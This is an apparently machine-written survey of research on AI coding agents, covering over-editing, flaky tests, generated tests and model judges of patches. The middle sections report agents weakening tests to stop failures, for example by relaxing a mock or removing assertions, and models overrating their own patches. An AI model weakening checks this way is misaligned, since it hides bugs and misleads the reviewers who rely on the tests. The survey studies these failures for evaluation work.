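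A one-line repair and a complete rewrite can pass the same tests, so a pass gives an agent no reason to keep its changes small. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (Chai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference by planting faults in working programs, so that the lines that need to change are known. Precision is roughly the share of a model's edited lines that the repair required. A model that changes ten lines to correct one scores 10 per cent.

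The table shows results for some of the models, all of which had instructions to make minimal edits. The single-line set has 5,751 programs with up to four faults each, and the multi-line set has 484 programs with larger faults, nearly half of them in files from real projects.

| Model | Set | Precision | Programs that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Single-line | 72% | 76% |
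| GPT-5.1-Codex | Single-line | 40% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Multi-line | 78% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Multi-line | 78% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5 | Multi-line | 61% | 84% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex have similar pass rates, but more than half of the lines GPT-5.1-Codex edited did not need to change. In one example, the related model GPT-5.2 rewrote an entire binary search, a standard way to find a value in a sorted list, instead of correcting the faulty lines.

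Test results did not make the edits more precise. When Chai and colleagues gave models up to three attempts, with the tests and error messages as feedback, more programs passed but precision stayed the same or fell. Claude Code reached only about 50 per cent precision with the same feedback. The instruction to make minimal edits did improve precision. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 points and GPT-5.1-Codex's fell below 20 per cent.

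Unneeded edits can also break a program that the model has otherwise repaired. In 39 per cent of the failed programs that contained some correct edits, the model had fixed all the planted faults but introduced new ones that made the program fail.

Agents do better on real bug reports. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, studied 6,728 successful patches for SWE-bench Verified by 18 newer models, including GPT-6 Astra. They removed each block of changed code in turn and reran the task's tests, counting the block as needed if a test then failed. The median model changed 2.3 times as many lines as the human developer, but 61 per cent of the extra edits were tests and 13 per cent were documentation, which a reviewer may welcome. On average, 11 per cent of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14 per cent in the developers'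 patches.

These results are compatible with the low precision in the planted-fault experiments. If an agent rewrites a 50-line function to correct one line, the rewrite may form a single block whose removal brings back the fault. Goel and colleagues would count the whole block as needed, while Chai and colleagues would count most of its lines as unnecessary. The comparison with developers is also uncertain. Under a second standard, which partly uses the developer's patch to decide what was needed, the agents did 4.5 points worse than the developers instead of 2.3 points better, but that standard favours the developers.

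Misleading test failures don't seem to cause much of this unneeded code. Agents wrote 83 per cent of it while constructing the repair, and almost none while exploring or reproducing the fault. Most of it was already there when their own tests first passed, so stopping then would have avoided very little. But Goel and colleagues studied only successful patches, so their sample excludes any agent that kept changing good code because of a false failure and ended up breaking it.

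Goel and colleagues ran extra checks on the unneeded code and found that 89 per cent of the blocks changed what the program did, for example by raising or suppressing an error on inputs close to those in the report. The task's tests pass with or without these blocks, so a reviewer has to read the code to judge whether the new behaviour is right.

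## How can the tests be made more reliable?

Some of these unhelpful changes start with a wrong test result, and a team can prevent them by fixing its tests. It can add cases where the tests are missing some and rerun tests that are flaky, but neither fix solves the other problem. Each fix can also introduce new errors.

| Error | Remedy | Main cost | Error it can introduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random failure | Rerun the failed test | Waiting and machine time | Accepts a patch that fails only sometimes |
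| Random failure | Quarantine the test | Lost protection | Misses faults that only this test catches |
| Random failure | Repair the cause | Developers' time and hundreds of test runs | Weakens the test or adds useless code |
| False pass | Add tests | A few dollars per task, plus human review | Rejects correct patches |
| Systematic false failure | Check the test against the requirement | Time from people who know the intended behaviour | Accepts wrong patches if the test becomes too loose |

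### Reruns

Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, automatically reruns a failed test up to five times. Haben, Habchi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* that a test that passes on any rerun counts as flaky, and only a test that fails every time blocks the build. A team can apply this rule without knowing why a test failed, but the rule usually lets through a patch whose timing fault makes a test fail only some of the time. Teams that rerun tests should therefore record the failures that disappear on a rerun and look closely at any test that became flaky after a patch.

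One rerun is often too few to reveal a flaky build. *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* examined 52,610 builds that developers of Java projects had rerun and found that 35,634 were flaky. About 29 per cent of the flaky builds needed more than one rerun before the result changed, and a few needed as many as 20. The median rerun build took two hours from its first start to its last finish, compared with two minutes for other builds. Some of those two hours probably passed before a developer noticed the failure, and automatic reruns would save that time.

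Rerunning tests usually costs less than the developer time lost to flaky ones. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026) cites an industrial study in which flaky tests took up at least 2.5 per cent of developers' productive time, while the cost of reruns was negligible by comparison.

Reruns also miss many flaky failures, because a flaky test can keep failing as long as the cause lasts. *230,439 Test Failures Later* (2024) cites a finding that the rerun feature in Maven, a build tool for Java, confirmed only 23 per cent of flaky failures as flaky. Rerunning the test later or on another machine should help more than rerunning it immediately.

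### Quarantine, and guessing which tests are flaky

A team can also quarantine a flaky test by removing it from the set that decides whether a change may merge. In *AI's "overnight" solution for our flaky tests took two weeks to adopt*, Meissner describes a project at the software consultancy thoughtbot where developers had labelled flaky tests for several years so that they could rerun them separately. These tests eventually caused 60 per cent of runs to fail in continuous integration, and Meissner stopped running them there.

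Quarantining flaky tests is quick, but these tests also find real faults. Haben and colleagues studied 10,000 consecutive Chromium builds, covering about nine months. More than a third of the regressions that the tests caught caused failures in a test that had been flaky at some point. The project could have missed these faults if it had ignored all those tests. It is safer to keep running quarantined tests and report their results separately, so that someone notices when a test that used to fail occasionally starts to fail every time.

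Some researchers have tried to predict flakiness from the words in a test's code, which would avoid the need for reruns. When Haben and colleagues applied such predictors to Chromium, 99.2 per cent of the tests flagged as flaky were flaky, but the predictors also labelled 76 per cent of the failures caused by real faults as flaky. Both figures are possible because few failures come from real faults. For example, if 100 of 10,000 failures come from real faults, a predictor that flags 9,800 of the 9,900 flaky failures and 76 of the 100 real ones is right in 99.2 per cent of its flags.

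About a quarter of those lost failures came from tests that the predictors had correctly called flaky, so better predictions about tests would not have saved them. When Haben and colleagues classified each failure instead of each test, the share of real failures labelled flaky fell from 76 to 20 per cent, though they still considered the method too weak to use. *230,439 Test Failures Later* found that flaky failures tend to repeat, which gives this approach some support. A team could compare a new error message with those from earlier flaky failures before deciding whether to trust the new failure.

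Language models do poorly at identifying flaky tests when they see only the test code. In *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?*, Berndt, Kessel and colleagues (2026) evaluated GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3-Coder-480b on two collections of Java and Python tests. They scored the models with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect classification. On the first collection, the best result was 0.27, from GPT-OSS with worked examples in its prompt, and most results were 0.12 or lower.

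In that collection, 85 per cent of the tests were flaky, so calling every test flaky gave a higher F1 score (which combines precision and recall) than any of the models achieved. The second collection, with 280 flaky tests among 8,574, is closer to an ordinary project. With the simplest prompt, GPT-OSS found about half of those flaky tests, but nine in ten of the tests it flagged were not flaky.

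Newer models might do better, but some of the information they need is missing from the test. Two of the researchers examined 50 flaky tests themselves and found that the code often didn't show the cause, for example when it lay in a helper function defined elsewhere. Berndt and colleagues also explain why earlier classifiers scored so well. One scored 91.5 per cent on a project by calling all its tests flaky. In another project, nearly every repaired test contained the same added line, so a classifier could score 96 per cent just by looking for that line.

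### Repairing the cause

Repairing the cause of a flaky test keeps the test in use, and one repair may fix several tests. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Hilton and Kapfhammer, 2025) grouped 810 flaky tests by how often they failed together. Three quarters belonged to a cluster, and the average cluster had 13.5 tests. An agent that receives flaky tests one at a time may therefore patch the same problem in a dozen places.

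The hard part of fixing a flaky test is finding the cause. Gruber and Fraser adapted spectrum-based fault localisation to flaky tests by counting a line as executed only if every run of the test executed it. Their method ranked the cause among the top ten statements for 55.6 per cent of the tests they studied.

Li, Behrang and colleagues (2025), in *FlakyGuard*, describe an agent that repairs flaky tests at Uber, where more than 6,000 engineers share over 100 million lines of code in the language Go. FlakyGuard works in five steps:

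1. It runs the test 1,000 times to obtain a failure. If the test never fails, it runs the surrounding group of tests 1,000 times, and gives up if that doesn't produce a failure either.
2. It records which functions called which during a failed run.
3. Starting from the test, it asks a language model which of the called functions are worth following. It then narrows the selection to about five.
4. The model reads those functions, names a likely cause and proposes a change to the test.
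5. FlakyGuard repeats the runs with the change in place, and sends it to a developer only if every run passes. It can try up to 18 changes per test.

Steps 2 and 3 are new in this design. In one example, a test used a mock, a stand-in for a real component, to check that the program called a certain function. The program made that call in the background, so the test sometimes finished before the call and failed. Given only the test code, a model changed the mock to accept either one call or none. That stopped the random failures, but the test would also have passed if the program never made the call. FlakyGuard followed the chain of calls through several files, found the background call and made the test wait for it.

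Over six months, FlakyGuard tried to repair 1,115 flaky tests. It reproduced a failure in 798 and produced fixes for 380 of those (47.6 per cent). Developers accepted 197 of the fixes (51.8 per cent), so about 18 per cent of the 1,115 tests received an accepted fix.

In a separate comparison on 295 reproducible tests, FlakyGuard found fixes for 194 that passed the repeated runs. The count was 134 for a version that gave the model only the test code, and 158 and 159 for the code-search methods from two general repair agents. These counts come from automatic checks, so they could include fixes that weakened the test.

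Developers rejected some correct fixes because they ignored the team's own test helper functions, were too long, or arrived after a developer had already repaired the test. But developers also rejected relaxed mocks like the one in the example, and a few fixes removed assertions. FlakyGuard is allowed to edit only test code, so if a sporadic bug in the program causes the flaky failure, any edit that stops the failure also hides the bug.

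### How many clean runs make a fix credible

If a test fails in a fraction *p* of runs and a fix does nothing, the chance that the next *n* runs all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table shows how many consecutive passing runs it takes to bring that chance down to 5 per cent, which is about 3 divided by *p*.

| Failure rate before the fix | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
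| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If a test failed once in 100 runs before a fix, it needs about 300 clean runs afterwards before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. Even then, the fix may be only partial. If it halved the failure rate to 0.5 per cent, that many clean runs would still occur about 22 per cent of the time.

FlakyGuard's 1,000 runs are enough to check a fix for a test that fails 1 per cent of the time, but not for one that fails 0.1 per cent of the time. A useless fix for the second test has a 37 per cent chance of passing all 1,000 runs. If an agent tries three useless fixes, the chance that at least one passes rises to about 75 per cent. An agent that tries several fixes should therefore repeat the runs for the one it selects.

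The arithmetic also assumes that conditions during the clean runs resemble those that caused the failures. *A Dataset of Reproducible Flaky-Test Failures* (2026) warns that a repaired test can become flaky again on certain days of the week, and 300 runs on one afternoon won't reveal failures that occur only on other days. Spreading the runs over several days and over both busy and idle machines gives better evidence than doing the same number in one session. The runs may still miss very rare failures. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* cautions that even its 10,000 runs per release couldn't guarantee finding every flaky test.

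### The work left after a quick fix

Meissner reports that developers at thoughtbot had tried several times, for a week at a time, to repair a group of flaky tests, and failed. Claude Opus 4.6 repaired them overnight by running the tests hundreds of times and analysing the failures. Batches of five runs were enough at first, because the errors occurred about 20 per cent of the time. As Claude fixed the common errors, Meissner told it to use batches of 10, then 50, then 100, until a batch produced no errors. A hundred clean runs make a remaining failure rate above 3 per cent unlikely, but rarer failures could remain.

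Making the changes usable then took two weeks. Each test typically had one useful change, often on the wrong line, and several that did nothing, such as fixed pauses, longer waits and instructions to look in a particular part of the page. The clean runs showed that the changes worked as a set, but not which ones were needed, so Meissner sometimes had Claude run the tests hundreds more times to prove that something it had added made no difference. Meissner also moved the useful changes to the right place, made similar ones consistent and applied them to other parts of the suite.

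The team could have merged all the changes on the first morning. Meissner thought that would cause more trouble later, because people and agents would copy the useless changes into other tests and believe they had fixed the next flaky failure. The group of tests returned to the continuous-integration runs about three weeks after being removed, and caused no failures on the main branch. Meissner would use Claude for this again, partly because it keeps repeating long runs with tiny changes in between, which people do badly.

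### Adding tests that catch wrong patches

False passes call for new tests, and researchers have tried two ways of generating them for SWE-bench. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, compared agents' patches with the reference patch:

1. They collected agents' patches that had passed the original tests.
2. They gave GPT-4o the issue, the original tests and an outline of the project, and asked it where new tests belonged. It narrowed the location from file to function to line, then wrote the tests.
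3. They ran the new tests on both the agent's patch and the reference patch, and flagged any difference.
4. Two of the researchers reviewed each flagged case to decide whether the original tests had been too weak.

One task required a plotting library to fit a curve to data with missing values. The original test left out values from both columns, and an agent's patch passed. The new test left out a value from only one column, which made the patch raise an error.

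The new tests revealed that the original tests were weak in 36 tasks across SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified. On the 26 affected tasks in Verified, 92 of the 584 patches that had passed the original tests failed the new ones. The study also found faults in the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs, which could treat a line of description as a test name. Together, the new tests and the corrected program exposed 345 wrong patches on the two benchmarks and changed 18 rankings on Lite and 11 on Verified. A team may therefore want to check how it collects test results before adding more tests.

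*SWE-ABS* goes further by writing deliberately wrong patches and looking for tests that catch them. Its first stage focuses on code that the original tests never run. GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference patch and the existing tests, and writes additional tests. It then reviews the new tests and loosens any that require details specific to the reference patch, such as the exact words of an error message. Next, a program traces which lines in the same function or class affect the changed lines or depend on them. If the tests miss any of these lines, GPT-5 writes more tests to run them.

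A test can run a line without detecting a mistake in it, so the second stage looks for mistakes that the tests miss. For each task, GPT-5 writes up to two subtly wrong patches that pass the original tests. A majority vote of three model judgements determines whether each patch concerns the issue and whether it behaves differently from the reference patch. If a wrong patch also passes the tests from the first stage, GPT-5 writes a test that the reference patch passes and the wrong patch fails.

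In one task, a file reader had to accept commands in capital or small letters, including the word "NO" for missing data. A deliberately wrong patch accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No", and none of the existing tests used "No". A new test that mixes capital and small letters would catch this patch and any agent's patch with the same error.

The table compares the two sets of added tests on 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents. All of these patches had passed the original tests for Verified. A task counts as strengthened if its new tests rejected at least one of them.

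| Added tests | Tasks strengthened, out of 500 | Patches rejected | Average fall in resolve rate | Agents that changed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 10 | 105 | 0.7 points | 24 |
| SWE-ABS, leaving out 53 tasks with over-strict tests | 206 | 1,683 | 11.2 points | 25 |
| SWE-ABS, after correcting those tests | 251 | 2,184 | 14.6 points | 30 |

The leading agent's resolve rate fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent, which moved it from first place to fifth. But the number of rank changes is a poor measure by itself. UTBoost's tests changed 24 ranks while lowering the average resolve rate by less than a percentage point, because several agents had been tied or nearly tied.

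Most of the improvement came from the simplest step, having GPT-5 write a first set of tests, which strengthened 190 tasks. Adding line tracing raised the number to 198, and adding the wrong patches raised it to 251. UTBoost used the older GPT-4o, so its much lower total may be due as much to the model as to the method.

The cost was modest, at about $2.50 per task, compared with $1.60 for UTBoost. Each task took about 18.5 minutes. These figures exclude the time people spent checking the tests.

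### Whether the added tests are over-strict

A generated test can reject a correct patch merely because it differs from the reference patch. *SWE-ABS* reports a manual inspection of the new tests for all 500 tasks, which found 53 tasks with over-strict tests. In one task, pytest crashed when it tried to display certain values. The reference patch fixed the crash and also cut the displayed text to 42 characters. The generated test required every patch to keep the text within 42 characters, a limit that was not in the issue.

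The researchers report this as an error rate of 10.6 per cent, or 53 of 500 tasks. But many of those tasks gained no test that rejected a patch. Among the tasks that did, roughly one in five had over-strict tests before the correction. A team that added such tests without reviewing them would replace many of its false passes with false failures.

The main finding doesn't seem to depend on the corrected tests, because the table still shows 1,683 rejected patches, or 15 per cent of the total, when all 53 tasks are left out. But some of the remaining rejections are debatable. In a Django task, 25 patches failed because they didn't convert a database password to text, so a numeric password caused an error. The paper's summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords. Wang, Pradel and Liu might have put these patches in their undecided group, and their stricter standard for calling a patch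 wrong probably explains part of the gap between their 11 per cent and the 20 per cent here.

### Without a reference patch

UTBoost and SWE-ABS both use the reference patch to work out the right answer. A team with an unrepaired fault has no reference patch, and an older experiment shows the effect of working without one.

Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2018) added generated tests to Nopol, a tool that repairs faulty conditions in Java programs, in *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*. The test generator ran the faulty program and recorded its output as the expected answer, so a test was wrong wherever the program's output was wrong. Suppose a calculator adds correctly except when the first number is 10, when it subtracts. For 5 and 5, the generator correctly records 10, and the test will catch a patch that breaks this case. For 10 and 8, it records 2 instead of 18,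 so the test will reject a correct repair.

UnsatGuided tries to discard the bad tests. It adds the generated tests one at a time and drops a test if Nopol can no longer find a patch that satisfies it along with all the others. This works only if the human-written tests already describe the faulty behaviour well enough to contradict the bad test.

Nopol produced patches for 42 of 224 faults in Defects4J. The extra tests reduced regressions in 16 of the 19 cases where the original patch had caused them. Of the 13 incomplete repairs, two improved and two got worse. The number of patches the researchers judged fully correct rose only from two to three. The method usually took an hour or less per fault, but one fault took an average of 24 hours.

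Later work changes this result more for benchmarks than for teams. In *SWE-ABS*, researchers classified 100 patches that their new tests had rejected. Of these, 35 were incomplete repairs and 47 had faulty logic. The *SWE-ABS* slides for a 2026 conference give 29 and 46 per cent instead. By either count, generated tests can catch many incomplete repairs if a reference patch supplies the right answers. The researchers say their method can't be used where only a description of the issue exists.

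A stronger model might work out the right answer from the bug report, but it could also misread the report, as the separate test-writing agents could. Without a reference patch, a team can still generate tests for behaviour it believes is right and use them to catch regressions, but a person should confirm the expected answers for the reported fault. Once the team has accepted a repair, it can use that repair as the reference for further tests, which can catch regressions the next agent introduces.

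### Checking tests against the requirement

A reviewer can find over-strict tests by checking whether the bug report, the documentation or the agreed behaviour supports each assertion. For example, nothing in the bug report about `split_bill` supports an assertion that the last person gets the spare cent. If the team doesn't care who gets it, the test should check only that the shares add up to the total and differ by at most a cent. If the accounts department does need the last person to get it, the test is right, and the requirement should be added to the bug report so that an agent doesn't have to guess it.

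Manual review takes time from people who know what the program is for, and they can still miss problems. Three developers reviewed each task for SWE-bench Verified, yet the pylint test that imports a function the task description doesn't name remained in the benchmark. At least six engineers reviewed each task in OpenAI's later audit.

Loosening a test too much can make it accept incorrect fixes. *SWE-ABS* covers an issue about a misleading error message in Astropy, an astronomy library. The first generated test required the exact message, with "time" as the expected column and "flux" as the one found. The loosened test checks only that the message contains both names and a few key words, so it would accept a message with the names swapped, the kind of misleading message the issue was about. Checking that "time" follows "expected" and "flux" follows "found" would allow different wording without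 accepting that mistake.

One way to check a test is to run it on a second correct solution, written from the description alone. If that solution fails, either the test or the description needs work. Dan and colleagues had engineers do this when they revised SWE-Bench Pro. *SWE-ABS* automates the check by loosening tests that reject a patch the models judge equivalent to the reference. But it tells GPT-5 to write only wrong patches, so any equivalent ones are accidental. In the paper's example, the equivalent patch differs from the reference only by a missing comment. A patch that similar will pass almost any test that the reference passes, so a useful second solution has to solve the problem in a different way. The similarity may also explain why the automatic check left so many over-strict tests for people to find.

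## Can bad repairs be filtered out instead?

A team that can't spare people to review its tests can instead limit which patches reach its reviewers, by choosing which faults the agent attempts and by screening the finished patches. Google has tried both, after an earlier evaluation showed that many of its agent's plausible patches were wrong.

### Plausible and correct patches at Google

In *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran a simple agent called Passerine on 178 bugs from Google's issue tracker. Some of the reports came from people, and others came from sanitizers, which watch a running program for faults such as memory errors, or from a tool that finds tests whose results depend on the order in which they run. Passerine used Gemini 1.5 Pro and made 20 attempts at each bug. The researchers manually compared its plausible patches with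 the human repairs and called a patch correct if it had the same effect.

| Source of the report | Bugs | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78 | 20 (26%) | 14 (18%) |
| Sanitizers | 50 | 39 (78%) | 31 (62%) |
| Test-order tool | 50 | 34 (68%) | 12 (24%) |

The gap is widest for the test-order bugs because the check ran the tests in only one order, so a patch could pass without removing the dependence on order. Passerine could also run that check itself, since the report said how to reproduce the failure. For bugs that people reported, the check was a hidden test from the human repair, and fewer wrong patches passed it. These figures count a bug as repaired if any of its 20 patches was correct, so a reviewer who saw only one patch per bug would find fewer correct repairs.

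### One filter before the repair and one after

In *Abstain and Validate*, Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2026) added two filters to Google's agent. One of them, the abstention policy, runs before the agent starts. Gemini 2.0 Flash reads the bug's title and description, a list of the agent's tools and its limit of 25 steps, then predicts "success" or "failure". The agent attempts the repair only if the model gives "success" a probability of at least 50 per cent. The better version of the prompt includes five guidelines, which say, for example, that the report should describe the problem clearly and point to the code concerned. With FixedBench's abstain-or-fix prompt, a model must judge whether a fault still exists, but here every bug needed a code change, and Gemini had to predict whether this agent could make it.

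The validation policy screens each finished patch:

1. It builds the code and runs the tests that depend directly on the edited files, or the reproduction test if the report has one. It rejects patches that fail, and attempts whose last test run failed.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the report and the original versions of the edited files, and writes a specification of what a correct fix should do.
3. In a second call, the model reads the specification, the patch and the agent's test results, and decides whether the patch fixes the bug.
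4. If the answer is yes, the policy calculates a confidence score from the probabilities of the words in the answer. The team can review every approved patch, or only those that score in the top quarter or top tenth.

The filter therefore still depends on the tests. A flaky or over-strict test can discard a correct patch in the first step, before the model reads it.

### What the filters gained and what they discarded

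The main experiment used 174 human-reported bugs, with 20 attempts at each. A patch counted as a success if it passed a hidden reproduction test. Cambronero and colleagues say that passing this test closely matches correctness for such bugs, although in Rondon and colleagues' smaller set, 6 of the 20 bugs with a plausible patch had no correct patch.

The success rate is the chance that a patch picked at random from those left for a bug passes the hidden test, averaged over the bugs that still have a patch. A filter can raise this rate without repairing any more bugs, because bugs with no patches left are excluded from the average.

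Without filters, the rate was 11 per cent, and abstention alone raised it to 21 per cent. Among patches that passed the build and test checks, the rate was 14 per cent. The model's yes-or-no verdict raised this only to 16 per cent, but keeping only the patches with the top quarter of scores raised it to 21 per cent, and keeping only the top tenth raised it to 29 per cent. The table shows the two policies together. Its last column is the product of the previous two and estimates how many bugs a team would repair if it reviewed one patch per bug.

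| Filters | Bugs left | Success rate | Bugs repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% | 20 |
| Abstention | 39 | 21% | 8 |
| Abstention and yes-or-no verdict | 33 | 29% | 10 |
| Abstention and top quarter | 25 | 35% | 9 |
| Abstention and top tenth | 12 | 53% | 6 |

The paper reports a largest combined gain of 39 percentage points, from the 14 per cent that the build and test checks achieve alone to 53 per cent. With the strictest filters, a reviewer reads 12 patches instead of 174 but finds about 6 good ones instead of 20. Adding the verdict to abstention repairs slightly more bugs than abstention alone because the verdict also helps to choose among the 20 attempts at each bug.

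Both policies discarded many good repairs. The agent had repaired 47 of the 174 bugs in at least one attempt. Based on the reported rates, abstention kept about 17 of these and removed the other 30, along with 106 of the 127 bugs that the agent never repaired. If the agent produced one successful patch for a bug, that patch would pass the yes-or-no verdict 54 per cent of the time, the top-quarter cutoff 36 per cent and the top-tenth cutoff 16 per cent.

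Cambronero and colleagues applied only the validation policy to machine-reported bugs, since those reports already contain an error trace or a reproduction test. On 198 Java bugs in which a program tried to use a missing object, the top-tenth cutoff raised the share of patches that people accepted from 38 to 62 per cent. On 50 sanitizer bugs, the acceptance rate rose from 50 to 62 per cent, or to 65 per cent when the model judged without a specification. But a reviewer who looked at four unfiltered patches per sanitizer bug had a 74 per cent chance of finding an acceptable one, which was higher than the acceptance rate with any of the filters.

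### A hundred patches

Suppose an agent produces 100 candidate patches, 20 of them correct, and each patch takes 15 minutes to review. A lenient filter keeps 75 per cent of correct patches and 40 per cent of wrong ones, which is close to the rates for Google's yes-or-no verdict. A strict filter keeps 15 per cent of correct patches and 4 per cent of wrong ones, which is close to the rates for Google's top-tenth cutoff.

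| | No filter | Lenient filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patches shown | 20 | 15 | 3 |
| Wrong patches shown | 80 | 32 | 3 |
| Share correct | 20% | 32% | 50% |
| Correct patches lost | 0 | 5 | 17 |
| Review time | 25 hours | 11¾ hours | 1½ hours |

Whether this is a good bargain depends on what a repair is worth. In an appendix, Cambronero and colleagues sketch a way to decide. Let *p* be the chance that a patch is correct, *V* the value of closing the bug, *C* the cost of leaving it open and *H* the cost of a review. Showing the patch is worth *pV* − (1 − *p*)*C* − *H* on average, and discarding it is worth −*C*. Showing it is therefore better when

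*p* > *H* / (*V* + *C*).

The lenient filter rejects 53 patches, of which 5 are correct, so *p* is about 9 per cent for a rejected patch. If each review takes 15 minutes, discarding these patches makes sense only if a correct repair is worth less than about 2 hours and 40 minutes of developer time. Switching to the strict filter saves another 10¼ hours of review but loses 12 more correct patches, which makes sense only if a correct repair is worth less than 51 minutes.

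Filtering becomes less worthwhile as the agent improves. If 60 of the 100 patches were correct, the lenient filter would save 9¾ hours but lose 15 correct patches, so it would be worthwhile only if a correct patch were worth less than 39 minutes of that time. The formula leaves out the harm done when a reviewer merges a wrong patch, and including it would favour filtering.

### Errors and blind spots of model judges

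A model that judges patches can make the same mistake as the agent that wrote them. In one of Google's examples, certain test results were supposed to link to a different page, but the report didn't include a way to recognise them. The agent guessed which data field to check and chose the wrong one. The model that wrote the specification for judging the patch chose the same field, so the judge approved the patch. The specification can also be wrong because the agent edited the wrong files, since the model that writes it sees only those files.

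Judges' error rates depend heavily on the task. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six recent models review short programs with clear requirements, and they made few mistakes. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), which Farrag repeated, had reported far more rejections of correct code. Some of the difference came from faulty labels, because the test code for one benchmark never ran its assertions.

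Patches for large projects are harder to judge. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) gave three models the issue text and patches from 35 agents for 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues at Google, 2025) studied 115 patches that had passed the reproduction tests for sanitizer bugs. Its judge used a list of requirements that a model drafted from the human repair and engineers then corrected.

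| Study | Code judged | Wrong code accepted | Right code rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farrag | Short programs | About 1% | 4–6% |
| Shi and colleagues | Sanitizer patches, with corrected requirements | 31% | 7% |
| Cambronero and colleagues | Patches for human-reported bugs, yes-or-no verdict | 42% | 24% |
| Li, medians for three judges | SWE-bench Verified patches | 40–66% | 10–22% |

A clear statement of the intended behaviour seems to matter a great deal. Google's judge accepted 42 per cent of the wrong patches with the generated specification and 93 per cent without it. But Shi and colleagues derived their requirements from a known repair, which a team doesn't have for a new fault.

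Li also found that, on the same tasks, judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. Part of this gap may come from the benchmark, because its tests reject some correct patches, and such patches probably make up a larger share of a strong agent's failures.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had models judge their own patches on 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its finished patches an average 73 per cent chance of success, but only 35 per cent passed. Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77 per cent against a true rate of 22, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61 against 27. The models would have rated a passing patch above a failing one only 51 to 58 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. SWE-Bench Pro's over-strict tests account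 for some of the overconfidence, and the models could read the code but not run it when judging.

Asking the judge to look for bugs helped. The share of failed patches that it gave at least a 70 per cent chance of success fell from 72 to 45 per cent. With GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the new prompt lowered the ratings of good and bad patches about equally, so the judge got no better at telling them apart.

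Using another company's model as the judge does not reliably solve the problem. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than other models' patches, but Gemini preferred GPT's patches to its own. Different models also make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap most among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve.

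The overlap is only partial, however. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.25 between the errors of pairs of models judging the same claims. Two judges that each accept 40 per cent of wrong patches would both accept 16 per cent of them if their errors were independent, and 22 per cent if the correlation were 0.25. At that correlation, a second judge would still remove nearly half of the wrong patches that the first one missed, though it would also reject more correct ones. None of these three studies measured the overlap on code patches.

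An imperfect judge can still be worth using. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes a judge at Meta that rejected 72 unacceptable patches and 11 acceptable ones in a trial. Meta put the judge into production because the company cared more about sparing engineers bad patches than about showing them every good one.

### People as the last filter

Human reviewers also make mistakes and disagree. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their projects had already merged. When three members of Shi's team judged 52 patches, each by their own criteria, their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three new reviewers who shared a detailed list of requirements reached 0.66.

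Engineers had to correct 44 of the 50 lists that the model drafted, mostly to remove demands that a correct fix didn't need to meet. The judge rejected 34 per cent of valid patches when it used the unedited lists and 7 per cent when it used the corrected ones.

A reviewer may also miss the same patches as the judge. Shi and colleagues' judge wrongly accepted 22 patches, and the human raters had initially disagreed about 14 of them. In the example of 100 patches, a reviewer who misses a tenth of the wrong patches would merge 8 of them without a filter and about 3 with the lenient filter. If the filter removes mostly the obvious mistakes, the reviewer will miss more than a tenth of those that remain.

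Many patches written by agents get little recorded human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects. Its counts imply that about 39 per cent had any recorded review, and only 16 per cent had one involving a person. Maintainers may read a change without leaving a comment, so the true share reviewed by people is probably higher. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) also finds that agents' pull requests get less review than people's and merge faster, though the share without review has been falling.

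*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that human reviewers' discussions of AI-generated code went through 11.8 per cent more rounds than their discussions of human-written code.

It isn't clear that hurried review has let more faults through. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had told its developers to double their output. Within a week of merging an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general, although the study couldn't determine whether a later fix was to the same code.

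A team could also use a filter to make review more careful instead of shorter. If reviewers spent the original 25 hours on the 47 patches that pass the lenient filter, each patch would get 32 minutes instead of 15. None of these studies measured how many more wrong patches a reviewer would catch with the extra time.

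## Should the signal be improved before the work is delegated?

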